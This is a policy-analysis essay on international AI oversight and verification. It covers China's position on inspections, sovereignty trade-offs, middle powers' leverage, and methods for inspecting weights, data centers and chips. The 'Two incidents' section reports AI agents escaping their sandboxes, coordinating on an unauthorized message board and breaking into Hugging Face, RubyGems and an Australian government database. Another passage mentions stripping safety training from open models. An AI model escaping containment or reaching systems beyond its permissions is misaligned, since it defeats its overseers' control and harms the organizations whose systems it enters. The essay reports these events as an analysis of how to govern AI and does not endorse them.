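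Chinese companies could accept the stronger form more easily than American ones. Many of them publish the weights of their models, so outside laboratories can already examine these. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to closed models and keep the weights secret. A global testing system might therefore expose more American secrets than Chinese ones, which gives Washington some reason to be suspicious of the proposal. But inspectors cannot learn about a company's unreleased models from published weights, and they can learn little about its training data or how many chips it owns. Chinese laboratories have as much to hide in these areas as their American competitors.

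### What non-interference means for inspection

China's principle of non-interference is compatible with inspections that a government accepts by signing a treaty. In Chinese diplomacy, the principle means that no outsider should impose itself on a country's internal affairs, which is close to what Krasner calls Vattelian sovereignty. China has already agreed to inspections as a member of the Chemical Weapons Convention, and it lets the IAEA inspect civilian nuclear facilities from a list that China itself draws up.

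The principle probably limits the kind of inspection that Beijing would accept. It favors arrangements in which the host agrees to each step, including which sites inspectors visit and which countries they come from. It would be much harder to reconcile with surprise visits to undeclared sites, or with an inspectorate whose members could extend its reach by majority vote. These limits would weaken verification in the places where a state would hide violations. If China chooses which data centers to declare, inspectors can check what happens inside those but can't discover any that it leaves off the list.

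Common standards would also be hard to enforce under this approach. When Li proposed WAICO in 2025, Chinese officials hoped it would gradually produce a global framework for AI governance "based on full respect for the differences in policies and practices among countries", China Daily reported. Standards based on that principle may help governments learn from one another, but they could hardly be used to find a government in breach, because it could defend almost any departure as a difference in national practice.

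### Two readings of Beijing's motives

Skeptics think China supports UN processes because they bind it so little. China's choices fit this reading. The UN's AI resolutions and scientific panel bind nobody, and China, like the United States, has a veto in the Security Council. The organization China itself designed asks less of its members on safety than many national laws do.

The position also benefits China diplomatically. Roytburg observes that Xi's language about human control lets Beijing present itself as the responsible party, and reports that looser chip controls were one of Xi's main requests at the September summit in Washington. dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance* (2026) reports that at the Security Council that week, China rejected a "quest for digital hegemony". Many governments that resent American control of chips and models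 would agree, whatever they think about AI safety. Trump claimed before the summit that China too wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is".

Others believe that Chinese leaders are worried about AI. In the Security Council's first debate on AI, in 2023, China warned that the technology should not become a "runaway horse". On September 14, 2026, the Chinese authorities released version 3.0 of their AI Safety Governance Framework, with an updated classification of risks and recommended countermeasures. Zhang (2026) reported in *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting* that the Foreign Ministry promised the next day to hold to a "bottom line of security".

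Diplomatic statements are weak evidence of China's views, since they are easy to make and meant for a foreign audience. The Communist Party's messages to its own officials are more informative. In November 2026, an essay from Qiushi, the Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who studies Chinese AI policy, called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

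Beijing also restricts its own companies. Since August 2023, Chinese rules have required many public chatbot services to pass a security assessment before launch. But much of that assessment concerns political content, so it is better evidence that Beijing is willing to control firms than that it fears humans losing control of a model.

Both readings could be true. A government can sincerely fear losing control of AI and still fear American inspectors more. Such a government would regulate AI at home, warn other countries about the risks, and avoid any commitment that would let in outside inspectors. China has done all of this, so its motives cannot be inferred from its conduct so far.

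None of China's main governance texts proposes a cap on AI training. The strongest American models are still ahead of the Chinese ones, so a cap would be the natural proposal if Beijing wanted global rules mainly to slow the United States. Its absence counts against the American suspicion that China's diplomacy is meant to restrain a competitor, but fits well with the view that Beijing wants no limit on itself.

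The proposed testing system could provide better evidence of China's motives. If China let a foreign laboratory examine an advanced model before release, it would risk exposing secrets, and it would be very unlikely to take that risk only to look responsible.

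## The case for giving an international body real authority

Supporters of international oversight argue that a government can keep all its legal authority over AI and still lack the control to protect its people from a system that a foreign company built under foreign law. In Krasner's terms, a state that refuses inspectors preserves its Vattelian sovereignty, because no outsider exercises authority on its soil. But it does not strengthen its interdependence sovereignty, the ability to control what crosses its borders. Supporters want states to accept some outside authority in order to recover some of that control.

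### Two incidents

The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little human help. They escaped from their sandboxes, computing environments meant to isolate them from outside systems, and coordinated through an unauthorized message board, according to the Center on International Cooperation's summary of findings by the UN's scientific panel. The agents took about 17,600 actions over five days, according to Hugging Face's reconstruction of the attack, as reported in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026). OpenAI has confirmed that its agents were also involved in a May incident at RubyGems, a service that distributes software for the Ruby programming language. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models reached other organizations' real systems during similar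 tests.

Hugging Face has French roots but is an American company, so American law covers much of what happened. The break-in is better evidence that a leading laboratory can lose control of its agents than that borders make the problem worse.

The Australian case fits the cross-border argument more closely. Australia had full authority over the government health statistics database that an OpenAI agent entered, and over anyone who attacked it from Australian soil, but it had no authority over how the American company trained the agent or what safeguards it chose. Australia could bar OpenAI's products from its market, but that would not stop an agent from reaching Australian systems over the internet.

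Neither incident was a catastrophe, and a statistics database is usually less sensitive than patients' files. Advocates treat the incidents as warnings of what more capable agents might do, a forecast that could be wrong. But the Australian case shows that an agent can get into the systems of a government that had no authority over its development.

### From shared danger to a third party

In September 2026, Yoshua Bengio told the UN Security Council of a threat "that none can contain alone" (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). If he is right, every state would benefit from restraint, but each has a reason to leave it to others. A state that slows its own laboratories bears all the disadvantages of the delay but gets only part of the benefit, because a rival's laboratories may still cause the harm. The blog post *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*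 (josefely, 2026) uses game theory to explain why a slowdown by one country alone does not work.

In a small example of the problem, two states each decide whether to restrain their laboratories or race. The table gives invented scores for one of the states, where higher is better.

| Its choice | Rival's choice | Score if racing only brings an advantage | Score if racing also endangers the racer |
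|---|---|---|---|
| Restrain | Restrain | 3 | 4 |
| Race | Restrain | 4 | 3 |
| Race | Race | 2 | 2 |
| Restrain | Race | 1 | 1 |

If racing only brings an advantage, a state scores one point more by racing, whatever its rival does. This would remain true even if an inspector confirmed that the rival was holding back. For the state to hold back, it would also have to expect to lose something by breaching the agreement, for instance because the rival would find out and start racing too.

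If racing also endangers the racer, the state does best to restrain its laboratories when its rival does the same. Let *p* be the probability the state assigns to its rival showing restraint. The state's expected payoff is then 1 + 3*p* from restraint and 2 + *p* from racing, so restraint is better when *p* is above one half. In this case, a credible inspection report could be enough by itself to make restraint the better choice, because it raises *p*.

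Which set of scores applies depends on what leaders believe about AI. A treaty advocate in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* argues that nuclear weapons give their owner an advantage over opponents, whereas a superintelligence that did not share its makers' goals would kill them along with everyone else. If Washington and Beijing both believed this, each would mainly need assurance that the other was complying. Trump has publicly dismissed such warnings, so for now an agreement would probably need penalties as well as inspectors.

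Bengio denies that anyone is forced to race. "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can," he told the Council, though he added that nobody should count on them to do so. That is a fair reply to the companies, any of which could spend less on its next model. The argument is weaker when applied to governments, since the US government could order American laboratories to slow down but not Chinese ones.

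Assurance requires more than each side's word. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, has called for independent verification instead of self-reporting. According to The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI, warning of* (2026), this is the demand the industry has most consistently resisted. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* proposes a treaty to stop the development of superintelligence and makes its stability depend on the ability to verify that every party complies.

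Rivals can check each other's compliance without a third party, as American and Soviet officers did when they inspected each other's missile sites at the end of the Cold War. But an American official who toured a Chinese data center to check whether it was within an agreed limit would learn much else besides, and would report all of it to Washington. An international inspector could report only whether the site complied, perhaps using methods that hide the underlying data even from the inspector.

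A third party's findings are also easier for other countries to believe. If the United States accused China of an illegal training run, other governments would have to guess whether the charge was true or just useful to the United States. They would have more reason to act on the finding of a body that had applied the same test to both countries. All this assumes that the inspectors would be discreet and neutral, which a government may well doubt.

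### What the speakers asked for

Many states wanted some kind of oversight by the time the Council met. The Center on International Cooperation noted that 128 of the 194 statements in that month's General Assembly debate mentioned AI, compared with five delegations four years earlier. The day before the meeting, twenty countries called for stronger oversight in a joint statement, according to The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI as Yoshua Bengio addresses* (2026).

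Bengio made the most demanding proposals. Developers would have to show independent experts that a system was safe to train, and then that it was safe to deploy. They would need liability insurance and a license, as makers of medicines and aircraft do. They would also have to monitor and report every security incident, using a common definition and a shared reporting mechanism. Bengio called for international agreements to guarantee that AI is safe by design, but did not say whether national governments or an international body would issue the licenses. That choice matters a great deal for sovereignty, because an international license would let outsiders, rather than the state, stop a company's work.

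Altman asked for less. Under his plan, states would disclose some secrets but keep almost all of their decision-making power. According to Xinhua, he said that companies should not build a system without strong evidence that they can align it, monitor it and keep it safe. He also wanted common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, a fast system for reporting and classifying incidents, and secure channels for governments and operators of critical infrastructure to warn one another of new vulnerabilities.

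Amodei told the Council that badly managed AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole", BNN Bloomberg reported. He began by proposing narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also proposed common tests for misuse and loss of control, and a system for notifying others of incidents that matter for global security. His most far-reaching proposal was verification that would let states check one another's commitments, because it would require someone to look inside a laboratory or data center.

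In Xinhua's account, neither executive asked for an international body that could halt a training run. Advocates outside the industry have gone further. In September 2025, more than 200 public figures, including ten Nobel laureates, called on governments to agree on binding limits by the end of 2026, with an independent body to enforce them. The Next Web reported that no such agreement existed four months before the deadline.

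### What powers a body could hold

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes an International AI Agency that would leave direct regulation to governments. Each state would require its companies to give notice of large training runs, assess their risks and submit to tests. The agency would check that national regimes met a common standard, and would also share the benefits of AI among its members, as the IAEA does with civilian nuclear technology. Belfield would build the agency gradually from cooperation between national AI safety institutes and try out audits and inspections of data centers only in the last phase.

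This agency would have modest formal powers, since it would monitor governments and not give orders to laboratories. But a companion treaty would bar states without a certified regime from importing the most advanced chips, so a failed certification could cut a country off from frontier AI. Belfield thinks such a ban would be practical because only one to three companies carry out many of the steps in making AI chips, while between 6 and 59 manufacturers supply each of the restricted goods with nuclear uses. The threat of losing chip imports would put little pressure on the United States, which controls much of the supply, and might not be enough to sway China, whose companies have trained strong models despite American restrictions.

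*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty that sets a threshold of *training compute*, the total amount of calculation used to train a model. Developers above the threshold would undergo audits of their models, information security and internal governance. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable. States would delegate far more authority to this network than to Belfield's agency, because they would lose the final decision on whether their own laboratories may continue development. "Unacceptable" is also vague, and Bradley and Kelley's point about vague mandates suggests that the network would have wide discretion in applying it.

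A weaker version of this treaty would keep the audits and drop the power to pause. The audits could still be intrusive, because auditors would need access to records and perhaps to facilities. But each government would decide for itself how to respond to a bad result.

States could reduce the need for inspections by giving up more authority. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* revives an idea from the early nuclear era, an international monopoly on the most advanced work. A monopoly would need less invasive monitoring, presumably because inspectors would only have to confirm that nobody else was running a large project. But states might lose a good deal of sovereignty, since none could build frontier models on its own. A government worried about its secrets might prefer a monopoly to an inspectorate, while one that wants to decide its own AI policy would find it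 much worse.

### Would the rules favor rich laboratories?

Critics see a commercial motive when the heads of leading AI companies ask for regulation. Safety cases, audits and insurance cost money, and a large company can spread the expense over far more revenue than a start-up can. If the rules keep new competitors out, the companies that asked for them will profit. Delangue, whose company depends on openly shared models, warned the Council about an "asymmetry of powerful AI" between a few companies and everyone else. He asked for mandatory sharing of full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an agent did, which would expose the leading laboratories more than it would protect them.

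The usual answer is to regulate only the largest training runs. Belfield uses a threshold of 10^26 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), about five times what OpenAI used to train GPT-4, and expects it to rise over time. International rules could then focus on five to ten of the world's biggest companies, whose compliance costs would be a small fraction of their development spending. University groups and small start-ups would stay far below the threshold.

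The answer is convincing only while danger depends on the size of the training run. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites experiments in which researchers undid a model's safety training with as few as ten examples, for less than 20 cents. Someone who does this to a small, freely available model stays far below any compute threshold. To catch such cases, regulators would have to lower the threshold or add other rules, and small developers would start to bear the costs. Belfield concedes that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would also weaken the case for his scheme.

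Even a high threshold burdens a company about to cross it more than the established laboratories, which already have compliance staff. Members could reduce this burden by funding the audits through a levy based on computing power. The commercial motive is a good reason to examine each rule closely, but it doesn't count equally against all of them, since some rules, such as a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons, don't protect any company's market share.

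### Could national measures be enough?

A state can protect itself without joining an international body by securing its own networks, regulating the laboratories on its territory, making developers liable for damage and restricting exports. It can do these things faster than governments can negotiate a treaty. One country's measures can also have effects far beyond its borders. According to Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, the American order of June 2026 kept two models offline worldwide for 18 days.

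Only the United States could have given that order. Australia can improve the security of its health databases, and should, but it can't switch off an American model or demand to know how the developer tested it. Most countries acting alone can only defend against attacks, and they have to stop every attempt.

The home country's power has limits too. Gomes argues that restrictions by one jurisdiction are unlikely to contain models whose weights are already public, since anyone can copy them. Smugglers also evade chip controls. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia processors between October 2024 and May 2025. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong reasoning model with public weights despite severe American limits on its hardware.

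An international body couldn't recall a published model either. It could do more at an earlier stage, by checking large training runs before the models are released and making sure that news of an incident in one country quickly reached the others. The case for giving it authority is therefore much stronger for overseeing the few frontier laboratories than for controlling how people use models already in circulation.

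The United States had about three quarters of the world's AI supercomputing performance in 2025 and China about 15 percent, according to figures Gomes cites. The two governments could regulate most frontier development under their own laws, if each trusted the other to do so. An international inspectorate would give countries like Australia a say they now lack, but it could not work without the United States and China, which need it least to regulate their own companies.

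## States without frontier labs: lower costs and different fears

Most governments would have little to show an AI inspector. The same inspection rules, applied to every member, would send inspectors to dozens of sites in the United States and to none in most of Africa. Governments without frontier labs therefore worry less about what inspectors might see than about who writes the rules and who can cut off their access to AI.

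### One clause, four countries

Suppose a treaty allows inspection of every site that can train a model with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold Belfield uses. Any computer could perform that many operations eventually, so the clause needs a time limit, say 100 days. Nvidia's H100, which analysts use as a unit of computing power, performs at most about 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. If a training run achieves 40 percent of that, a site with *N* chips needs 10^26 / (*N* × 0.4 × 10^15) seconds. For 30,000 chips this comes to 96 days, so the clause would cover sites with roughly the power of 30,000 H100s or more.

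The research institute Epoch AI finds large AI data centers through satellite images and building permits. In November 2026 it tracked 99, of which 37 were in five American states: 15 in Texas, seven each in Ohio and Virginia, and four each in Nebraska and Iowa. Some of the 99 are unfinished, but nearly all appear to pass 30,000 H100-equivalents at full size, judging by site data that Globaia (2026) took from Epoch. The true American total is higher, since the 86 sites tracked in September held only about 44 percent of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

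Only three of those 86 sites were Chinese, which Globaia's *The Build-out* attributes to the limits of open sources. The maximum number of sites China could have had is easier to estimate than the actual number. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the computing power smuggled into China through 2025 at about 660,000 H100-equivalents, roughly a third of the country's total. That total would be about two million, enough for some 65 sites if each had only the minimum needed to qualify.

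| Country | Sites the clause would cover | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| United States | At least several dozen | Some known sites are unfinished and many others are untracked |
| China | At least 3, at most about 65 at the end of 2025 | China publishes little about its computing infrastructure |
| Norway | At least 1 | Other sites may exist or be under construction |
| A typical African state | Probably 0 | Trackers may have missed sites |

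The African figure is based on limited coverage. In August 2026, Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* listed 75 sites in North America, Europe and Asia, and none in Africa. But a survey cited in TechRepublic's *Global Divide* found that a single Harvard institute had more computing power than all African-owned AI facilities combined, so an African-owned site above the threshold is unlikely, though a foreign company could still build one.

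Sites with the same computing power can differ in how hard they are to inspect. Alibaba's data center at Zhangbei has the equivalent of about 32,000 H100s, but it uses some 213,000 H20s, which Nvidia weakened to comply with American export rules. A site in Dalton, Georgia, has the same computing power with 12,750 newer chips. Inspectors who had to account for every chip would have nearly 17 times as many to check at Zhangbei. China would also reveal more than the United States just by declaring its sites, since many of the American ones are already in public records.

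Norway's site, with about 51,000 H100-equivalents, belongs to the American company CoreWeave. Norway would have to admit the inspectors, but most of the secrets inside would be American. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, distinguish between the country where a company is headquartered and the country where it operates, and warn that neither connection alone gives a government control. A treaty would have to specify which of the two governments is responsible for the site.

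Small changes in the definition can exempt whole countries. A 2023 American executive order, since revoked, made cloud companies report clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second (Ansari, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). Such a cluster would need about 100,000 H100s and, at full speed, would perform 10^26 operations in 11.6 days. With that cutoff, the Norwegian site and Zhangbei would both escape inspection. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which Epoch rates at 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, would be almost exactly at the cutoff. Governments that help draft the definition therefore have a way to protect themselves that other governments lack.

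### Safety rules as a way to deny technology

A treaty may impose costs even on a state with no site to inspect. To buy the most advanced chips under Belfield's scheme, a poor country would have to write laws, staff a regulator and pass an outside review. Much of that expense is fixed, so it would be a greater burden for a small government than for one with fifty data centers to regulate.

Pakistan's warning to the Security Council about denial of technology was an objection of this kind, although its foreign minister also called human judgment and control over AI the top priority. Roytburg interpreted the warning as aimed at American chip controls, or at regulation that would favor a few leading models over open ones. The objection holds even if everyone acts in good faith, because somebody has to decide which buyers are safe, and the governments that now do so are also the ones whose companies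 profit from staying ahead. A buyer who is refused cannot tell whether the reason was danger or competition.

Pakistan's own history also shows why suppliers refuse. Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had led its uranium enrichment program, confessed in 2004 to passing nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. A rule that never denied anyone anything would not have stopped him. Pakistan's complaint is more persuasive as a demand for published criteria and a right of appeal. An international body could provide both, but an exporting government has little reason to.

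Denial can also make a company less safe, as Clément Delangue argued from the July break-in, when safeguards in closed American models blocked his team at Hugging Face and it had to turn to an open Chinese model. He told the Council that control of AI by a few companies and countries was a bigger risk than powerful AI itself. Hugging Face makes its money from open models, so it has an interest in that conclusion. The safeguards also had a purpose, because a defender's request to analyze malicious code can look much like an attacker's. But the companies could have recognized a legitimate defender if they had agreed in advance on how to do so. Currently, an American firm alone decides whether a hospital or power company abroad is a legitimate defender.

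Developing countries have long made the broader case for access. At a summit in Havana in September 2023, the Group of 77, a coalition of more than 130 developing countries, rejected "technological monopolies" and other practices that hinder their development. China, which works closely with the group, used similar language in its 2026 position paper. The African Union's continental AI strategy, which its Executive Council endorsed in July 2024, addresses risks, but much of it is about skills, data, infrastructure and investment. Neither the Havana declaration nor the African Union strategy proposes international inspection of frontier laboratories.

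That emphasis makes it harder to win support for a treaty built around catastrophe. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a 2026 memo from Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance, found that policy debates in many middle powers and emerging economies center on dependence and on foreigners extracting value. (Middle powers are states with real influence but far less than the United States or China.) Rogue AI agents and engineered diseases seem more remote than the loss of informal jobs. The memo draws on a workshop held in June, before the break-in at Hugging Face and the Australian incident became public, so opinion may have changed since.

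The middle powers do not form a bloc. Canada joined the twenty-country call for stronger oversight in September, and France convened the Security Council meeting. India has focused on building AI at home.

### "AI sovereignty" as national policy

Many governments have responded to dependence with programs for *AI sovereignty*. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?*, define it as a range of strategies that increase a country's capacity to make its own decisions about AI, short of complete self-sufficiency. The motives they list include security, economic growth, models that work in local languages, and influence over international rules. According to Chavez (2026), in *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft*, governments were backing nearly 130 projects in more than 50 countries in January 2026, up from about 40 in some 30 countries in 2024.

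India's program shows what such a policy can achieve. The government allocates subsidized computing power from several providers, controls access to national data collections and pays for models in Indian languages. It still depends on American chips. Chavez calls this a hybrid, in which India controls the layers it can and builds alternatives in case the United States changes its terms.

Washington's rival plan for "sovereign AI" on American technology gives partners only partial control. They decide how to configure and use a system, but the chips, cloud services and leading models remain under American control. American law can also compel companies under its jurisdiction to hand over data stored abroad. Chavez points out that the administration has promised neither uninterrupted access nor a right to move to another supplier. The suspension of Anthropic's newest models in June 2026 demonstrated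 the risk of losing access, and the Stanford memo records that foreign reaction focused more on the American "kill switch" than on what the models could do.

Domestic programs have not yet shifted the balance of computing power. Using Epoch's data, 何 (2026) reported in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that the United States took 78 percent of the AI computing power added worldwide in the first half of 2026, compared with 72 percent of all capacity added since 2022. According to Epoch AI, projects that Nvidia classes as sovereign AI made up around 15 percent of its AI sales in 2025, but companies rather than states appear to own most of them. Tanner and colleagues conclude that almost no country can control every layer of AI, and recommend spreading dependence across several partners.

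A cheaper option is to use open models. Chatham House, a London research institute, judges that relying on foreign open models is significantly better for middle powers than relying on closed ones, though it is still a form of dependence. A developer cannot withdraw weights that a country has already downloaded, but it can decline to publish the next version. Countries that rely on open models therefore have a reason to oppose international rules restricting the release of weights, even when those rules would not burden their own companies.

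### Gaining information and a vote

For a state with no frontier model, membership in an oversight body could increase sovereignty. *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren't* (GZERO Media, 2026) reports that people in nearly 150 countries use AI, but *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (ITU, 2025) cites Oxford researchers who found that only 32 countries host data centers suited to advanced AI. A health ministry in one of the other countries may have to choose a model based on tests that the developer ran and published itself. The ministry has no right to see the full results, and its parliament has no say in the safeguards.

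An international body could give that ministry test results and incident reports, and give its government a vote on what counts as a frontier model. The government would gain influence over decisions it never controlled. In return, it would pay dues and accept that other members might outvote it. It would also need some specialists to use the information, though it could share those specialists with other countries.

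How much these states gain from international oversight depends on the leading states. If the United States stayed out, the oversight body could say little about American models beyond what outsiders can learn by using them. Under strict secrecy rules, a member might likewise learn only that a laboratory had passed inspection.

The leaders can fairly object that one-state-one-vote rules would give members with nothing to inspect the majority they need to tighten a clause that binds only a handful of states. A treaty could guard against this by requiring every state with a covered site to consent before the threshold changes. The states without laboratories would then keep their information but lose much of their influence over the limits. Some of them also have reason to vote carefully, because a country that is exempt when it signs may not be exempt for long. CoreWeave's Norwegian site went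 from construction to operation in about 18 months.

### Promises of restraint from the leaders

Leading states could also try to reassure others by binding themselves. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider how the United States might convince adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They do not assume that AI could give the United States that much power, but a rival might attack first if it believed so, and the United States would benefit from removing that motive.

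One method is a *costly signal*, which reveals a government's intentions or changes its incentives by attaching a cost to some choice. For example, a president might publicly promise to respect other countries' sovereignty, so that breaking the promise would damage America's reputation. Another method is a *foreclosure guarantee*, which makes it difficult or impossible for the United States to carry out the threat later.

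Public promises face two problems. Patell and Guest call the first the *power shift*. Suppose breaking a promise would do 10 units of harm to Washington's reputation and bring 5 units of benefit, so Washington has reason to keep its word. If AI later raises the benefit to 50, the same promise is worthless, and rivals can foresee this today. The second problem is the *type shift*: a new president may want different things, or the same president may change after acquiring so much power. American voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country profited.

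But a promise may help even if a rival doesn't fully believe it. The rival has to judge whether an overwhelming advantage is possible, whether the United States will get it, and whether the United States would then use it against the rival. If, to use invented numbers, the rival put these chances at 50, 60 and 40 percent, each assuming the one before, the chance of all three would be 12 percent. A pledge that halved only the last figure would lower the total to 6 percent, which might be low enough for the rival to prefer waiting to war.

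Most states without frontier laboratories have a more ordinary fear, that Washington will cut off their access to AI. A contract could ease this fear by limiting the grounds for suspension, requiring notice and letting the customer move its data and systems elsewhere, and Chavez proposes terms of this kind. The Stanford memo goes further and considers assured access to frontier models in return for commitments on safety and security. It also reports that many countries do not see the United States as a credible long-term partner. Countries that hold this view would want some way to retaliate if the United States broke its word.

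### What leverage do they have?

Taiwan has the strongest position in the supply chain because TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip there, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chipmaking machines. Neither state can easily use its position against the United States, though in theory either could demand a great deal. Taiwan relies on American support against China, and the Dutch government restricted ASML's exports to China after American pressure.

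Energy is more widely available, but the evidence that it gives states leverage is mixed. Chatham House thinks it may be middle powers' greatest source of leverage, because electricity could become the main constraint on AI by 2030. Lokshin (2026), in *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, modeled trade in computing among 85 countries for the World Bank and found that cheap power rarely makes a developing country a competitive exporter. Hardware makes up most of the cost and has a world price, so production costs differ by only 12 to 20 percent between countries, and modest doubts about regulation or financing can cancel the advantage. Both findings can hold if power becomes scarce everywhere, because a country with spare electricity and a trusted government could then bargain hard, though not with a low price alone.

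States can also bargain with minerals and data, and the Stanford memo mentions India's data and Brazil's energy as things the United States wants. It warns that such leverage may work only once, because suppliers and customers will look for alternatives after the first threat. A country that cut off mineral exports to win a seat on an AI council might lose its export customers even if it got the seat.

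Governments with large markets can repeatedly use access to those markets as leverage. The European Union requires developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations to assess risks and report serious incidents, and foreign companies must comply if they want to sell there. The EU thus obtains information about American models without sending inspectors to the United States. Few other governments have a large enough market to do this alone, since a company could withdraw from a small one.

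Smaller states could pool their purchasing power. The Stanford memo discusses a "third stack" of open models and varied hardware, with a coalition of middle powers agreeing on common buying standards. Each member would be tempted to leave for a better private deal, and Washington might well offer one to break up the group. Collective refusal in the UN is easier to organize, as the 117 to 2 vote on the scientific panel showed, but that vote did not oblige the United States to cooperate with the panel.

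None of this would be enough to make the United States or China admit inspectors to their data centers. A coalition of large buyers might still obtain test results, timely incident reports and notice before a suspension, which the leading states would find much easier to accept than inspections.

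## What inspectors could learn from weights, data and data centers

An inspector with a copy of a model's weights can run the model, while one with only a count of chips can only estimate what the chips' owner is able to train. Some inspectors may also secretly work for an intelligence service, as happened with UN weapons inspections in Iraq in the 1990s, so governments have to consider what a spy could take as well as what an honest inspector would report.

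### Weights

Suppose a model has 10^12 parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights, and each takes one byte to store. The model then takes up one terabyte, or 8 × 10^12 bits. A line that carries 1 gigabit (10^9 bits) per second can transmit it in 8,000 seconds, about 2.2 hours. At two bytes per parameter, the transfer would take 4.4 hours. A visitor could carry either version on a pocket-sized drive.

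The thief would need fairly little hardware to run the stolen model. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 of them could hold the one-terabyte version, and two standard servers with eight chips each would leave some room for the calculations. Training a model at Belfield's threshold of 10^26 operations, by contrast, would occupy 30,000 H100s for about three months. The thief could also remove the developer's safeguards, as researchers have done cheaply with open models. A stolen copy loses value as better models appear, but the developer can never get it back.

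Inspectors can run most tests without taking a copy of the weights, and the owner can make theft much harder by restricting how much data leaves the building. At 1 megabit per second, transferring one terabyte would take about 93 days. An inspector who leaves with only a thousand pass-or-fail results takes away at most a thousand bits of information.

The owner can also encrypt the weights so that only approved hardware can read them. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes such a standard from the company OPAQUE. The standard's public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of evidence from real chips.

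### Training data and code

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) describes a scheme in which developers would declare their model weights, training code, training data and records of how people use their models. Developers would use technology that hides the contents from inspectors. Without this protection, inspectors would learn most of what a laboratory knows.

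Training code and the choice of data show a competitor how the developer got its results. Restricting the flow of data does little to protect these methods, because an inspector could write down a useful discovery on one page or remember it. A competitor that learned the method would still have to pay for its own training run, but it could use the method in every later model too.

The data can also contain other people's secrets. Usage records include whatever customers typed, which may include medical questions, legal advice or a company's unreleased designs. If a government has trained a model on intelligence reports, a rival who read them might identify the sources. Inspectors looking for prohibited material would have to search all of this themselves or have a program do it.

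### Data centers

Suppose a government declares a site with 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second. A rival can assume that training achieves 40 percent of that speed and that a large run lasts 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds. It then multiplies:

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 operations

That is three times Belfield's threshold. At any efficiency between 30 and 50 percent, the result would still be between 2.3 and 3.9 × 10^26. A chip count alone therefore gives a good idea of the largest model the site could train in a season, but it does not show whether the owner trained one large model, trained several small ones or served customers. A power meter or a record of network traffic could help determine which.

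How much a rival would gain from what inspectors learn is debatable. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* argues that frontier companies in the United States and China probably already understand the industry's general technical measures, so publishing them would hardly change the balance between the two countries. The argument is weaker for Chinese sites, because outsiders know much less about them than about American ones.

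Baker and colleagues also consider declaring who owns which chips much less sensitive than declaring what the chips did, because a competitor cannot directly use the ownership information. An enemy might use the chips' locations to choose military targets. But the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were despite the same risk, and a government can protect a site by deterrence or physical shielding.

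If a site does military work, a rival that could follow its activity hour by hour might also notice a surge before an operation. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, advise governments to keep AI facilities away from advanced military equipment, so that inspectors can visit the facilities without seeing the equipment. They also suggest research on data centers in shipping containers, which armed forces could move to undisclosed places while others continued to monitor the computers inside.

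### Checking without looking

Proposals for *confidential verification* would let an inspector check compliance without seeing the underlying data. Most use a *hash*, a short string of characters calculated from a file. Any change to the file produces a different hash, and nobody can practically rebuild a large file from its hash. A developer can therefore give the inspector a model's hash today and reveal the model months later inside a protected facility. If the revealed model's hash matches the original one, the developer has not swapped the file.

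Baker and colleagues divide the inspector's job into four checks:

- the declared work took place as described
- it complied with the rules
- the known data centers did no other large-scale work
- there are no hidden data centers

A government that wants to cheat will target the check that is easiest to defeat, so an agreement is about as strong as its weakest check. Confidential methods help most with the first three checks. To find hidden sites, governments would have to track chips from the factory onward, study satellite images and use their intelligence services.

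### Guarantees built into the chip

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor. Everything that enters or leaves the chip would pass through this processor, which would count operations and sign a statement about them with a secret key. The processors on many chips could combine their counts, so the inspector would learn only that a model took fewer than, say, 10^26 operations. If someone tried to open the case, a detector would erase the key.

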